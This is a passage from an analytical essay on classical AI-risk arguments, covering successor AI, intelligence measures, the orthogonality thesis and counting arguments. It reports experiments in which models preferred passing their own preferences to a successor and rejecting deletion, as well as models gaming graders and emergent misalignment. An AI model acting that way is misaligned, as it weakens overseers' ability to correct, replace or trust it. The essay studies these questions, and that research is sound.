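The same models answered another question very differently. In this scenario, the model was about to disappear without a backup and had to decide whether its successor would keep its preferences or get different ones, with no option to defer to the operator. The models chose to keep their own preferences in 98% of their answers. It's hard to say which answer, if either, predicts what a model would do with real control over a successor.

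Hao and Ho also trained versions of these models on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's parameters or its goal. The dialogues contained no wishes or recommended actions. Models that learned to identify with their goal chose the successor as their continuation 44% of the time, up from 4%. Models that learned to identify with their parameters rejected a plan to delete those parameters 45 percentage points more often, but models that identified with their goal rejected a plan to replace it only 8 points more often. Omohundro and Bostrom expected an agent to protect its goal for instrumental reasons, whereas these models seem to have acquired a protective attitude just from a description of what they are. However, they were answering multiple-choice questions about hypothetical cases and had no means to act.

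In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a better one and tested it in conversations. It could then adopt the draft and continue, or declare that it had finished. The two Claude models stopped on their own in every run, and Claude Opus 4.5 usually did so within three rounds. GPT-4o stopped in only 11% of its runs, and one run that Stroganov extended reached 101 rounds. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred as stated values throughout, though the wording changed.

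This experiment is the closest of these to the classical picture, but it supports Omohundro less than it first seems to. The models' parameters never changed, so the same trained network judged every draft, and it isn't surprising that it kept approving of honesty. In the self-modification Omohundro had in mind, a rewrite could change the judging network too. Stroganov also measured what the prompts said, not how the models behaved.

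Experiments show that an AI system can work competently for a long time towards whatever goal its prompt currently contains, so competence alone doesn't give an AI a reason to resist a change of goal. But the models tested lack the power to protect a goal, so the experiments can't rule out a superintelligence that has both a lasting goal of its own and the power to protect it.

### Who shapes the next model?

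AI companies now use existing models to help build their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. Claude also does some of the research. In one project, Claude agents studied how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

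People also still set the overall direction, which Anthropic describes as the main remaining human advantage, but they have less control over the details. Claude now writes code faster than people can review it, and another copy of Claude checks each proposed change for faults.

A new model that starts from random parameters inherits nothing directly from the old one, but the old one may have written some of the new model's training text, graded its answers or programmed its tests. Liu and colleagues showed that values can pass through training text. They trained small models on the output of a larger model with a political leaning, and the small models picked up the leaning even though the tasks included no explicit opinion questions. An AI could therefore pass on its values without trying to, and developers who read the training data might see nothing wrong.

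The copy may not be exact, either. Liu and colleagues found that training exaggerated whichever opinion was more common in the data, though much less when models reasoned before answering. If each generation writes training data for the next, a mild leaning could become an extreme one without anyone intending it, but they didn't test this over several generations. The classical debate largely overlooked the possibility that a goal could grow more extreme in this way, rather than staying fixed or wandering at random. Anthropic similarly worries that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors, though it also thinks the models may be aligned well enough to solve the problem themselves.

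In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes laws that would limit how fast AI can improve itself. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the waiting period could grow over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

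To address the problem of inherited values, developers would need to discover a new model's dispositions before it starts to influence the next one. What they can find out during the wait therefore matters more than its length. Two weeks may be enough to catch a model that cheats on its tasks, but a disposition that can pass through ordinary training data is much harder to find if nobody knows what to look for.

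## Is intelligence one quantity that can simply increase?

Amodei's proposed limit on how fast AI may improve itself raises the question of what is improving. The classical authors called it intelligence and mostly treated it as a single quantity that a machine could have more or less of.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis puts intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. Yudkowsky liked to draw the intelligence axis for audiences. In *My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008), it is a horizontal line with a mouse near the left end, then a chimpanzee, then a "village idiot" with Einstein close beside him. The line continues far to the right, where Yudkowsky puts such things as a Jupiter-sized brain.

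The drawing supports step 2 of the classical argument. If the whole human range is that short, an AI that moves along the line at a steady pace will go from the village idiot to Einstein almost at once and keep going, so people will get little warning. Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far to the right.

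Whether Yudkowsky was right depends on what the line measures. He put the two men close together because their brains have the same parts and nearly the same design. But a small difference in design can make a large difference in ability, as Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote to a similar comparison. If the line measures discoveries in physics, Einstein is far ahead and the village idiot is level with the mouse. In chess, AI took decades to cross the human range. A program first won a tournament game against a person in 1967, and it took another 30 years for one to beat the world champion in a match.

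### Two definitions of intelligence

Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which doesn't require an agent to be fully rational. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on any future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Perhaps that is irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, and therefore highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense. The definition specifies which skills count as intelligence, but not how to combine skill at predicting the weather with skill at planning a war.

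In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a formula for combining them:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent's policy $\pi$ is the rule by which it chooses actions, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its intelligence score. $E$ is the set of all environments a computer could simulate, and $\mu$ is one of them. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 in the score, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. An agent therefore scores highly by doing well in many environments, and simple environments count most.

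Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. A more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the programming language, or strictly, on the "reference machine" that runs it. For example, there might be only two environments, one that rewards an agent only for pressing a left button and another that rewards it only for pressing a right button.

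| | Reference machine 1 | Reference machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the left-button program | 3 bits | 6 bits |
| Length of the right-button program | 6 bits | 3 bits |
| Score of an agent that always presses left | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Score of an agent that always presses right | 1/64 | 1/8 |

The left-presser scores higher under the first machine and the right-presser scores higher under the second, though neither agent has changed. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved a much stronger result, that for any policy a computer can carry out, some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score. They chose a machine on which the shortest programs describe worlds where all rewards stop forever as soon as the agent departs from that policy. AIXI, the theoretical agent that is optimal under one machine, can score close to zero under another.

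Nobody would choose such a perverse machine in practice, but rejecting it requires deciding which environments matter more. That is a judgement about the world and what people care about in it, so it can't be derived from the formula.

### How weights decide the ranking

Simpler measures have the same problem. Suppose system A scores 90 on one ability and 20 on another, while system B scores 60 on both.

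| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 20 | 55 | 69 |
| System B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

B leads if both abilities count equally, and A leads if the first gets more than 4/7 of the weight (about 57%). If the first ability is writing software and the second is comforting the bereaved, a technology company and a hospice will disagree about which system is more intelligent without either being wrong.

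In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that for every model that gives a system a general intelligence score of, say, 3.56, another model will be about equally plausible and give a very different score. They also point out that the idea of an "intelligence explosion" requires a way to order intelligences from lower to higher, because a graph of exponential growth in intelligence puts intelligence on the vertical axis.

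*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines an agent as general only relative to a stated distribution of tasks, a way of scoring them, and a budget of time, computing power and tools. The weight given to each task is therefore part of the definition, and a small change in the weights can change whether a system counts as general. For example, suppose a system needs an average of 0.85 to pass, and scores 0.9 on most tasks but 0 on a few hard ones. It passes with 0.855 if the hard tasks make up 5% of the test, but fails with 0.846 if they make up 6%.

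### Is "smarter than humans" meaningless?

In a 2017 *Wired* essay, Kevin Kelly, the magazine's founding executive editor, concluded that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do. Kelly expected AI to bring many new kinds of thinking, each good at different things, and saw no single scale on which machines could surpass people.

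He was right about the ladder, but the phrase can still mean something. Add a system C to the example, with scores of 95 and 65. It beats A and B on both abilities, so it has the highest average for any non-negative weights. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) defines greater intelligence this way, as being higher on at least one dimension and lower on none. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence works similarly, since a system that greatly exceeds people in nearly all cognitive tasks will outrank them on nearly any sensible weighting.

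This answer works for a finished superintelligence but not for the systems that come before it. A and B can't be ranked without weights, and the same is true of most pairs of real systems. We therefore can't assume that AI will reach a stage at which it equals people overall and then improve from there. The entry *general intelligence* in an online reference work on AI alignment notes that a mind may even be general without being roughly human-level. People have many abilities that evolved for running, throwing stones and outwitting each other, so a mind weaker than ours and without them might still be far more general than a chimpanzee's.

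Chollet, an AI researcher, made a different objection in 2019, that researchers confused intelligence with skill, which developers can increase by adding training data. If one player reaches a certain standard at chess after 50 games and another needs 5 million, they have the same skill, but the first is better at learning. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. His measure is also relative to a range of tasks, so it doesn't restore a universal scale. But it would give a lower rank to a system that had practised everything on the test.

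### An explosion with several abilities

In a review of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Ernest Davis accused him of treating intelligence as "a potentially infinite quantity with a well-defined, one-dimensional value". Bensinger replied in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that this was unfair. The book says that one could instead represent a mind's abilities as a surface in a many-dimensional space. It also says that learning that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455 would tell us nothing about what the AI could do, since it might just be brilliant at IQ tests. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence* agrees with Davis that the book should have said more about this.

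Bostrom did use a single quantity when he modelled an intelligence explosion. The speed of improvement in his model is the effort and skill that go into improving the system, divided by how hard it is to improve:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

If the AI does most of the work of improving itself, a rise in its intelligence $I$ increases the optimisation power, which raises $I$ further. Bostrom called treating intelligence as a single dimension a simplification and said his equations were only illustrations.

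The philosopher David Chalmers managed without the word "intelligence". Suppose people build a system that is better at programming than they are. It can then build a system that is better still, and so on. If programming ability goes along with other reasoning abilities, those will grow too. A simple version with two abilities shows how much depends on the second step. Let $P$ be an AI's programming ability and $S$ its skill at manipulating people:

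$$\frac{dP}{dt} = aP, \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = bP$$

As long as $a$ is positive, programming ability grows exponentially. Growth in social skills, $S$, depends on $b$, which measures how much they improve as programming ability increases. If $b$ is zero, the AI becomes a phenomenal programmer but gets no better at manipulating people.

Bensinger accepts that the argument for an intelligence explosion has to address this spillover. *Superintelligence 8*, another set of notes from the reading group on Bostrom's book, gives a reason to expect some. An AI very good at AI research might use that skill to build its own social skills, much as a company with good engineers can design a product for a market it doesn't yet know. This is plausible for skills that an AI can practise against an automatic grader, like chess or programming, but it is harder to build skills that depend on slow feedback from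 the real world, which probably include manipulating governments.

### Does more intelligence bring more power?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, object to the use of "intelligence" for a different reason. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as something like a separate species. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they split intelligence into capability and power, defining power as the ability to change one's environment. An AI can be extremely capable without much power, and they expect people and organisations to keep most of the control while more jobs consist of supervising AI.

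People 50,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today but couldn't have endangered every gorilla on Earth. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to accumulated knowledge and technology, which challenges the comparison with gorillas that opens Bostrom's book. Members of the reading group raised a similar doubt in 2014. One asked why Bostrom credited general intelligence with human success if people succeeded because they could pass on what they had learned. Another answered that even Stone Age people had spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did.

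Both could be right, since people needed enough intelligence to start accumulating knowledge and then thousands of years to accumulate it. An AI wouldn't have to wait as long, because its developers train it on much of what people have written down. Bensinger adds that scientists who thought a million times faster than people could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. He grants that this would help less if the next discovery required a new particle accelerator, which takes years to build however fast anyone thinks.

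Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that capability alone doesn't put an AI in control. But this is less reassuring if people hand over power themselves, and companies are already giving AI agents access to their code, files and accounts.

A very narrow ability might also be enough to gain power. One member of the reading group imagined an AI that could only trade shares but did it so well that it acquired much of the world's wealth. Another replied that governments would first close the stock markets and make traders sign paper contracts in person. A capable system can fail to become powerful in this way, though this outcome depends on people noticing in time and agreeing on what to do.

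### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the classical argument isn't valid because "intelligence" means different things in its premises. They reduce the argument to two premises, first that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and second the orthogonality thesis. They accept both, but think the first is true of general intelligence, which includes everything people can do with their minds, and the second only of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal.

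Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a general and a foot soldier. The soldier finds good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep asking what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A chess program is like the soldier, since it only searches for good moves on the board. In the classical stories, however, the program realises that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon say that a program able to consider such things should also be able to ask whether winning matters. If it can, it might give up its dangerous goal, and if it can't, they doubt that it is general enough to take over the world.

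Häggström replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. Noticing the off switch and planning a bribe are both ways to win more games. A superintelligence could consider the claim that winning doesn't matter without accepting it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false claims, such as that the Moon is made of green cheese. Similarly, if "utility" means games won and everything else is equal, an agent that cares only about winning at Go will reject the claim that killing everyone has negative utility, because by its own standard the utility is zero.

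This answers the charge of ambiguity. Stepping back from the board helps the agent to win, but questioning the value of winning changes nothing unless the agent finds a reason that motivates it. But Häggström admits that his defence is partly circular, because he assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of the theory he is defending. The assumption is much less safe for a trained model, which has no written goal to use as its standard.

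Müller and Cannon disagree with the classical argument more about its logic than about the practical danger. They think that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly.

### Is there a general factor in AI models?

A single scale would be more defensible if abilities rose and fell together. In people they tend to, since those who do well on one kind of mental test usually do fairly well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, known as $g$. Bensinger saw no obvious reason to expect anything as informative in AI, but researchers have since looked for it with the same statistical method. In its simplest form, the method assumes that

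$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is how far model $i$ scores above or below average on test $j$, $g_i$ is the model's general ability, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on that ability, and $e_{ij}$ is the part of the score that general ability doesn't explain. If the $e_{ij}$ are small, one number per model predicts most of its scores.

In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the rest, and a single general factor fitted the scores well. Larger models scored higher on this factor, though with diminishing returns. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors described the results better than one. They interpreted these as reasoning, comprehension and basic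 language modelling.

These results count against the strongest version of Kelly's view, because they show that abilities don't vary independently. But a general factor describes differences between models, and it may exist mainly because some developers use more data and computing power than others. Similarly, big cities have more museums and more burglaries than small ones because they have more people. The method also can't detect a weakness that all the models share. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so the test has no effect on the factor.

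In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues found a weakness of this kind. They defined artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult, and tested models on ten abilities taken from a leading theory of human intelligence. Each ability was worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, but both models got zero for storing new long-term memories. The equal weighting is again a choice. If models were scored only on their weakest ability, both would get zero, and GPT-5 would show no improvement over GPT-4.

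Abilities can also be uneven within a single subject. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* asks how a system that outperforms people on advanced mathematics can fail at elementary-school problems, or answer a question perfectly and then struggle with a reworded version. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people read too much into such mistakes. An image classifier that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle has a blind spot, but people fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

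### Fast but uneven progress

ARC-AGI-3 tests the kind of learning Chollet had in mind. It puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the aim. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The difference supports Majumdar's point that a score depends on the tools and conditions as well as the system.

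The rise took eight months, compared with 30 years for chess, so it fits Yudkowsky's drawing much better. Such a fast rise also makes it risky to rely on any particular weakness for safety. Someone who felt safe in March because AI couldn't learn an unfamiliar game would have needed another reason by November. But one test can't show that all abilities are rising together, and developers tend to work on whatever weakness a well-known test has exposed.

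The critics' argument still holds if progress is fast, as long as it remains uneven. There may be no single day when AI becomes human-level, and we won't be able to judge how well a system can run a company from an impressive result in mathematics. An AI that is brilliant at hacking but poor at remembering its plans might also be easier to stop than the superintelligence in Bostrom's book.

The unevenness of AI abilities is less reassuring if it leads people to dismiss the danger until an AI surpasses them at everything. Humans gained control over the future of bats without matching them at sonar. An AI that was far better than people at AI research, hacking and strategy could be dangerous even if it still made mistakes that a child would avoid.

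## Does the orthogonality thesis say anything about the AI that is actually built?

The idea behind Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that even if we could place every AI on a single scale of intelligence, we couldn't infer an AI's goals from its position. Step 3 of the classical argument, that a superintelligence need not care about people, comes from this thesis. But people use the thesis to defend at least four claims, and a good argument for one may not support the others.

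| Short name | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | A highly intelligent mind with almost any final goal could exist | A law of logic or physics that rules out many such minds |
| Buildable | People could build a highly intelligent AI with almost any final goal | Many goals that no method within human reach could produce |
| Independent | Among the AIs people are likely to build, ability is no guide to goals | A tendency for abler AIs to have better goals, or worse ones |
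| Probably bad | The superintelligence people build will probably have a goal that leads to catastrophe | A way of building AI that usually gives it tolerable goals |

### What Bostrom argued for

Bostrom argued in 2012 that such minds are possible. He drew on David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. On that view, an AI could learn everything there is to know about kindness and still want only paperclips. Bostrom also argued that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate on their own. An agent might have another desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. Müller and Cannon, who reject the classical argument, accept the thesis when intelligence means the ability to reach goals.

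The orthogonality thesis is not about what engineers can easily do, as Bostrom acknowledged in a footnote. Yet he suggested twice in the main text, without argument, that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on an online forum for effective altruists, points out that this implies a fairly strong relationship between intelligence and goals. If simple goals are easier to build in, the AIs that people build will tend to have them.

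The remark is reasonable if programmers write the goal down, since a few lines of code can define the digits of pi but not happiness. But it is a poor guide to what training produces. A language model gets its first dispositions from human writing, and it would take a strange training process to leave it caring only about pi. In *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares take nearly the opposite view to Bostrom's. They think the only preferences that today's training makes especially easy to instil are complex, weird and unintended ones. They may be right, but they add that this point is unrelated to the orthogonality thesis.

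### Armstrong's argument about what people could build

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), tried to show that people could also build such minds. He conceded at the start that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excluded Bostrom's mind that wants to be stupid, as well as any agent whose goal is so complicated that the agent needs twenty years to check what it is. He then looked for ways to give a human-level AI almost any other goal.

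People already have an enormous range of final goals, and their instrumental goals vary even more. Someone with a gun to their head will fill in forms, walk dogs or bomb villages, and the threat doesn't make them less intelligent. Armstrong suggested building a similar threat into an AI. A simple routine would measure progress towards some goal and erase the rest of the AI if there was too little. The rest of the AI, whose own goal is to survive, would then put all its ability into the goal being measured.

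For a superintelligence, he imagined an Oracle, an AI that accurately answers questions about the likely results of any action. Connected to a human-level AI with goal $G$, it would allow the pair to choose

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P_{\text{Oracle}}(o \mid a)\,G(o)$$

The Oracle supplies the probability of each outcome $o$ if the pair takes action $a$, and the human-level AI supplies the value $G(o)$ it places on that outcome. People could build a superintelligence with a different goal by replacing $G$ and keeping the same Oracle. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is compatible only with certain goals must therefore think nobody can build an Oracle.

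The replacement works only if the predictions and the goal are separate parts. Armstrong noted that the thesis is trivially true of an AI whose makers can swap its utility function, so he set that case aside and tried to cover neural networks and other designs with no separate utility function. But the Oracle reintroduces that separation. A language model refuses some questions and flatters the people who ask others, and these habits come from the same network as its knowledge, so it isn't a neutral predictor that someone can attach to any goal.

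Still, Armstrong needs only one method that works, and emergent misalignment suggests that goals can be crudely separated from abilities. A few thousand examples of insecure code can't have taught GPT-4o English or chemistry, so its new malicious disposition must have drawn on abilities it already had. This makes it plausible that people could build capable AIs with a very wide range of goals, though Armstrong didn't claim to have proved even that. He added that the first AIs will come from a particular team with particular methods and a narrow target, so for designers the thesis is "mainly limited to a warning" that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

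### Are goals and ability independent?

People often take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". The forum essay reports two polls on this. In the first, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In the second, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that readers easily confuse a claim about what is possible with a claim about correlation.

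Armstrong's paper may encourage this. It opens with a list of scientists with very different morals, from the humanitarian Darwin to Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological weapons experiments on prisoners. The list shows that brilliance doesn't guarantee goodness, but it can't show that the two are unrelated, just as a list of tall women and short men can't show that height is unrelated to sex.

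Independence would mean that

$$P(\text{bad goal} \mid \text{high ability}) = P(\text{bad goal})$$

If an AI's goals were independent of its ability and 2% of weak AIs had dangerous goals, then 2% of superintelligent ones would too, and developers could learn a lot about the strong ones by studying the weak ones. A pessimist therefore needs a separate reason to think that bad goals are common to begin with, perhaps from counting the possible goals, or that they become more common as ability grows, which would mean that goals and ability aren't independent.

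### The thermostat and its dial

Garfinkel accepts that an AI could in principle pursue almost any goal intelligently. Using the example of the cleaning robot, he objects that developers don't make a machine capable first and choose its goal later. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he treats a goal as a useful way of explaining behaviour. For example, we can think of a thermostat as trying to keep a room at a steady temperature. The metal strip inside it, which expands as it warms and cuts off the current, gives the thermostat both its goal and its ability. Similarly, the chess rules that engineers wrote for Deep Blue made it both act as if it wanted to win and play well. He also sees no clear division in human evolution between genes for intelligence and genes for goals.

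Turning a thermostat's dial from 18 to 25 degrees changes its goal without changing its ability, though no setting will make it control humidity. If someone put a minus sign in front of a chess program's score for each position, the program would start looking for ways to lose. But it would probably lose less skilfully than it used to win, because its engineers had tuned its shortcuts to find strong moves.

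A prompt can give a language model a very wide range of goals. In the simulated stock fund, the newer GPT models switched from pursuing profits to lowering emissions when researchers edited their instructions. A model's trained dispositions are harder to adjust separately from its abilities, because the training that teaches it to finish long tasks also affects what it will do to finish them. Goals and ability can therefore develop together, as Garfinkel says, but the finished system can still serve goals that its developers never considered.

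Garfinkel's interviewer, Lempel, asked whether the link would weaken in a more general robot. Garfinkel saw no reason why it should, and imagined a cleaning robot that also shops, checks email and helps plan military invasions. But it is much harder to check whether an invasion plan or a city plan is good than whether a carpet is clean.

### Does intelligence need values to work?

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen goes further than Garfinkel and argues that an intelligence without values wouldn't work at all. He starts from the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI about how a machine can ignore the endless possibilities that don't matter. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, the number of ways a chess game could go is

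$$30^{60} \approx 4 \times 10^{88}$$

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10{,}000^{500} = 10^{2000}$ possible 500-word answers, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. No computer can check them all, so an intelligent system has to discard nearly all of them without checking them.

Heylighen thinks values filter what an animal has to consider. A bitter taste makes it spit out a poisonous berry without working out what the poison would do. Language models learned to do something similar from human writing, in which people's sense of what is relevant is mixed with their sense of what is acceptable. A model asked to maximise paperclip production will consider machinery and materials but never human flesh. An AI whose only goal was to maximise its paperclip count would have no such filter. To remove every obstacle to production, it would have to consider hurricanes,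 rust, termites and nesting birds, as well as the side effects of every remedy.

Chess is a bad example for this argument, because programs beat the world champion decades ago without examining $10^{88}$ games and without any human morals. They needed a quick estimate of which positions were promising, and the only value behind that estimate was winning. A paperclip maximiser could likewise learn that the price of steel matters more to its goal than nesting birds. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* generalises the point with a thought experiment. If aliens paid us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of them, so a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same reasoning. It wouldn't need to find the best possible plan, just as a blackmailer can write an effective letter without considering $10^{2000}$ alternatives.

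Heylighen is more convincing when he says that language models absorb human values, but human writing contains more than approved opinions. Although he thinks training texts are highly unlikely to include criminal plans for murder or theft, crime novels, court reports and histories are full of them. Emergent misalignment suggests that models learn from the wrongdoers in these texts too. Later training also affects whose values a model acts on.

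If knowledge and values really are inseparable in language models, the orthogonality thesis could still be true. According to Arbital, it requires only that some possible design can have a given goal, and particular designs may be much more restricted. But a defender who gives this answer is no longer using the thesis to predict what language models will do. Heylighen still sees a danger from AI agents that could copy themselves with variations. Selection would favour those that spread best, and they might end up competing with people for electricity.

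### Knowing what is right under pressure

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only tiny titanium cubes. They think it could "ace a written exam on ethics" and go on making cubes, much as a person who has to sell cubes to feed their family wouldn't stop because cubes are boring. They are arguing about a possible mind and offer no test of a real one.

Thorstad argues that real models' moral understanding makes them much less prone to exploit a badly specified goal. Many known examples of goal misgeneralisation come from very simple systems, such as an agent that kept collecting keys when it should have been opening chests. Any current language model can explain why that is a mistake, and no known example comes close to the kind of error that would cause a catastrophe.

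But a model can explain a mistake and still make it, as Gwern found when ChatGPT defined rhyme correctly and then rhymed anyway. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) notes that models are far more capable than three years earlier, yet flattery and unsafe use of tools remain problems. The experiment on o3 is better evidence because it put the model under pressure. The late snapshot could presumably explain what a promise was, but whether it kept one depended heavily on what it predicted the grader would reward.

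That snapshot had no safety training, though, and the model that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests was also one of the most capable. Ability and good conduct may well go together among the AIs that companies release, which would be evidence against the two being independent. If so, a likely reason is that some companies work hard on both, and the pattern may not continue once companies can no longer recognise good conduct.

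### What the thesis was for

Defenders of the thesis mainly wanted to rebut the view that greater intelligence is enough to make an agent good. This view has had serious supporters. Armstrong cites the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that consistency requires every agent to respect other agents' freedom and well-being, and one AI researcher took this argument as a starting point for machine morality. A single possible exception is enough to refute a claim about every intelligent agent. Armstrong repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

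Arbital concludes from the thesis that people can build a nice AI, and that if they try but make a mistake, the AI won't automatically decide to be nice. It makes a separate claim that methods within human reach can produce both nice AIs and ones that aren't, and calls this the core of the case for working on the problem.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) combines the thesis with instrumental convergence and reasonably concludes that if agents with most possible goals tend to seek power, developers shouldn't be extremely confident before deployment that their own AI won't. When the result could be human extinction, this is a good reason to test an AI very carefully, but it doesn't show how likely catastrophe is or make it the default outcome.

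Yudkowsky and Soares do make a claim about the AI that is likely to be built. In *Instrumental Convergence*, another page of their supplement, they say that superintelligences built with current methods can end up with an "enormously wide variety" of final goals that researchers can't easily predict or shape. They need evidence about training to support this, because the orthogonality thesis covers only what is possible in principle.

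If the thesis were false, that wouldn't necessarily be good news either. In the comments on Arbital's page, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that 99% confidence in it was far too high. But he thought human values were much more likely than paperclips to be a goal that a powerful AI couldn't have. For example, a powerful AI might be able to keep a stable goal only if the goal concerns its own sensory inputs. Intelligence would then limit which goals an AI could have, and might rule out human welfare.

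## Can counting possible goals show that most AIs would be dangerous?

The orthogonality thesis allows for an AI with almost any goal, but it doesn't make any of those goals likely. Pessimists often add a counting argument. They reason that nearly all possible goals would be bad for people, so the AI that somebody builds will probably have a bad one.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes a 2008 passage in which Yudkowsky asked readers to picture a map of every possible mind. All humans fit inside a tiny circle in one corner, within a larger but still tiny circle for all biological life, and other minds fill the rest. Bostrom similarly describes a space of possible minds in which humans form one small cluster. Yudkowsky's map works well for its original purpose, which was to warn people against assuming that other minds resemble ours. It becomes a counting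 argument only when someone treats building an AI as something like picking a point on the map at random.

An online essay, *counting arguments in ai safety*, gives the general form of the argument. If we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we will probably get an X, unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. For AI, the space contains possible goals, and the Ys are the few compatible with our survival. The exception matters a great deal here because developers train AI to get a Y.

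### What does "most" mean?

The probability that an AI has a dangerous goal is

$$P(\text{danger}) = \sum_g P(g)\,D(g)$$

where $P(g)$ is the probability that the AI ends up with goal $g$, and $D(g)$ is 1 if that goal is dangerous and 0 if it isn't. A counting argument gives every goal the same probability. If there were 1,000 possible goals and 990 were dangerous, the answer would be 99%.

But there are infinitely many possible goals, and we can't compare infinite collections by counting. We can pair every dangerous goal, such as making paperclips, with the same goal plus a condition that makes it harmless, such as making paperclips without harming anyone. By this method, harmless goals are at least as numerous as dangerous ones. An AI may be less likely to acquire the harmless goal, because it is more complicated or because "harm" is hard to define. But that is an argument about which goals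 are likely, and counting was supposed to make such arguments unnecessary.

The claim that most goals are dangerous requires a probability measure, a rule that gives each collection of goals a weight. The classical texts never supply one. Bostrom comes closest when he remarks that a goal like calculating pi is probably easier to build into an AI than a goal like human welfare.

### A theorem about keeping options open

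Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave "most" a precise meaning. (Turner later argued that trained systems need not pursue reward.) In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function $R$ gives it a reward for each state it visits. An optimal policy is a way of behaving that collects as much reward as possible.

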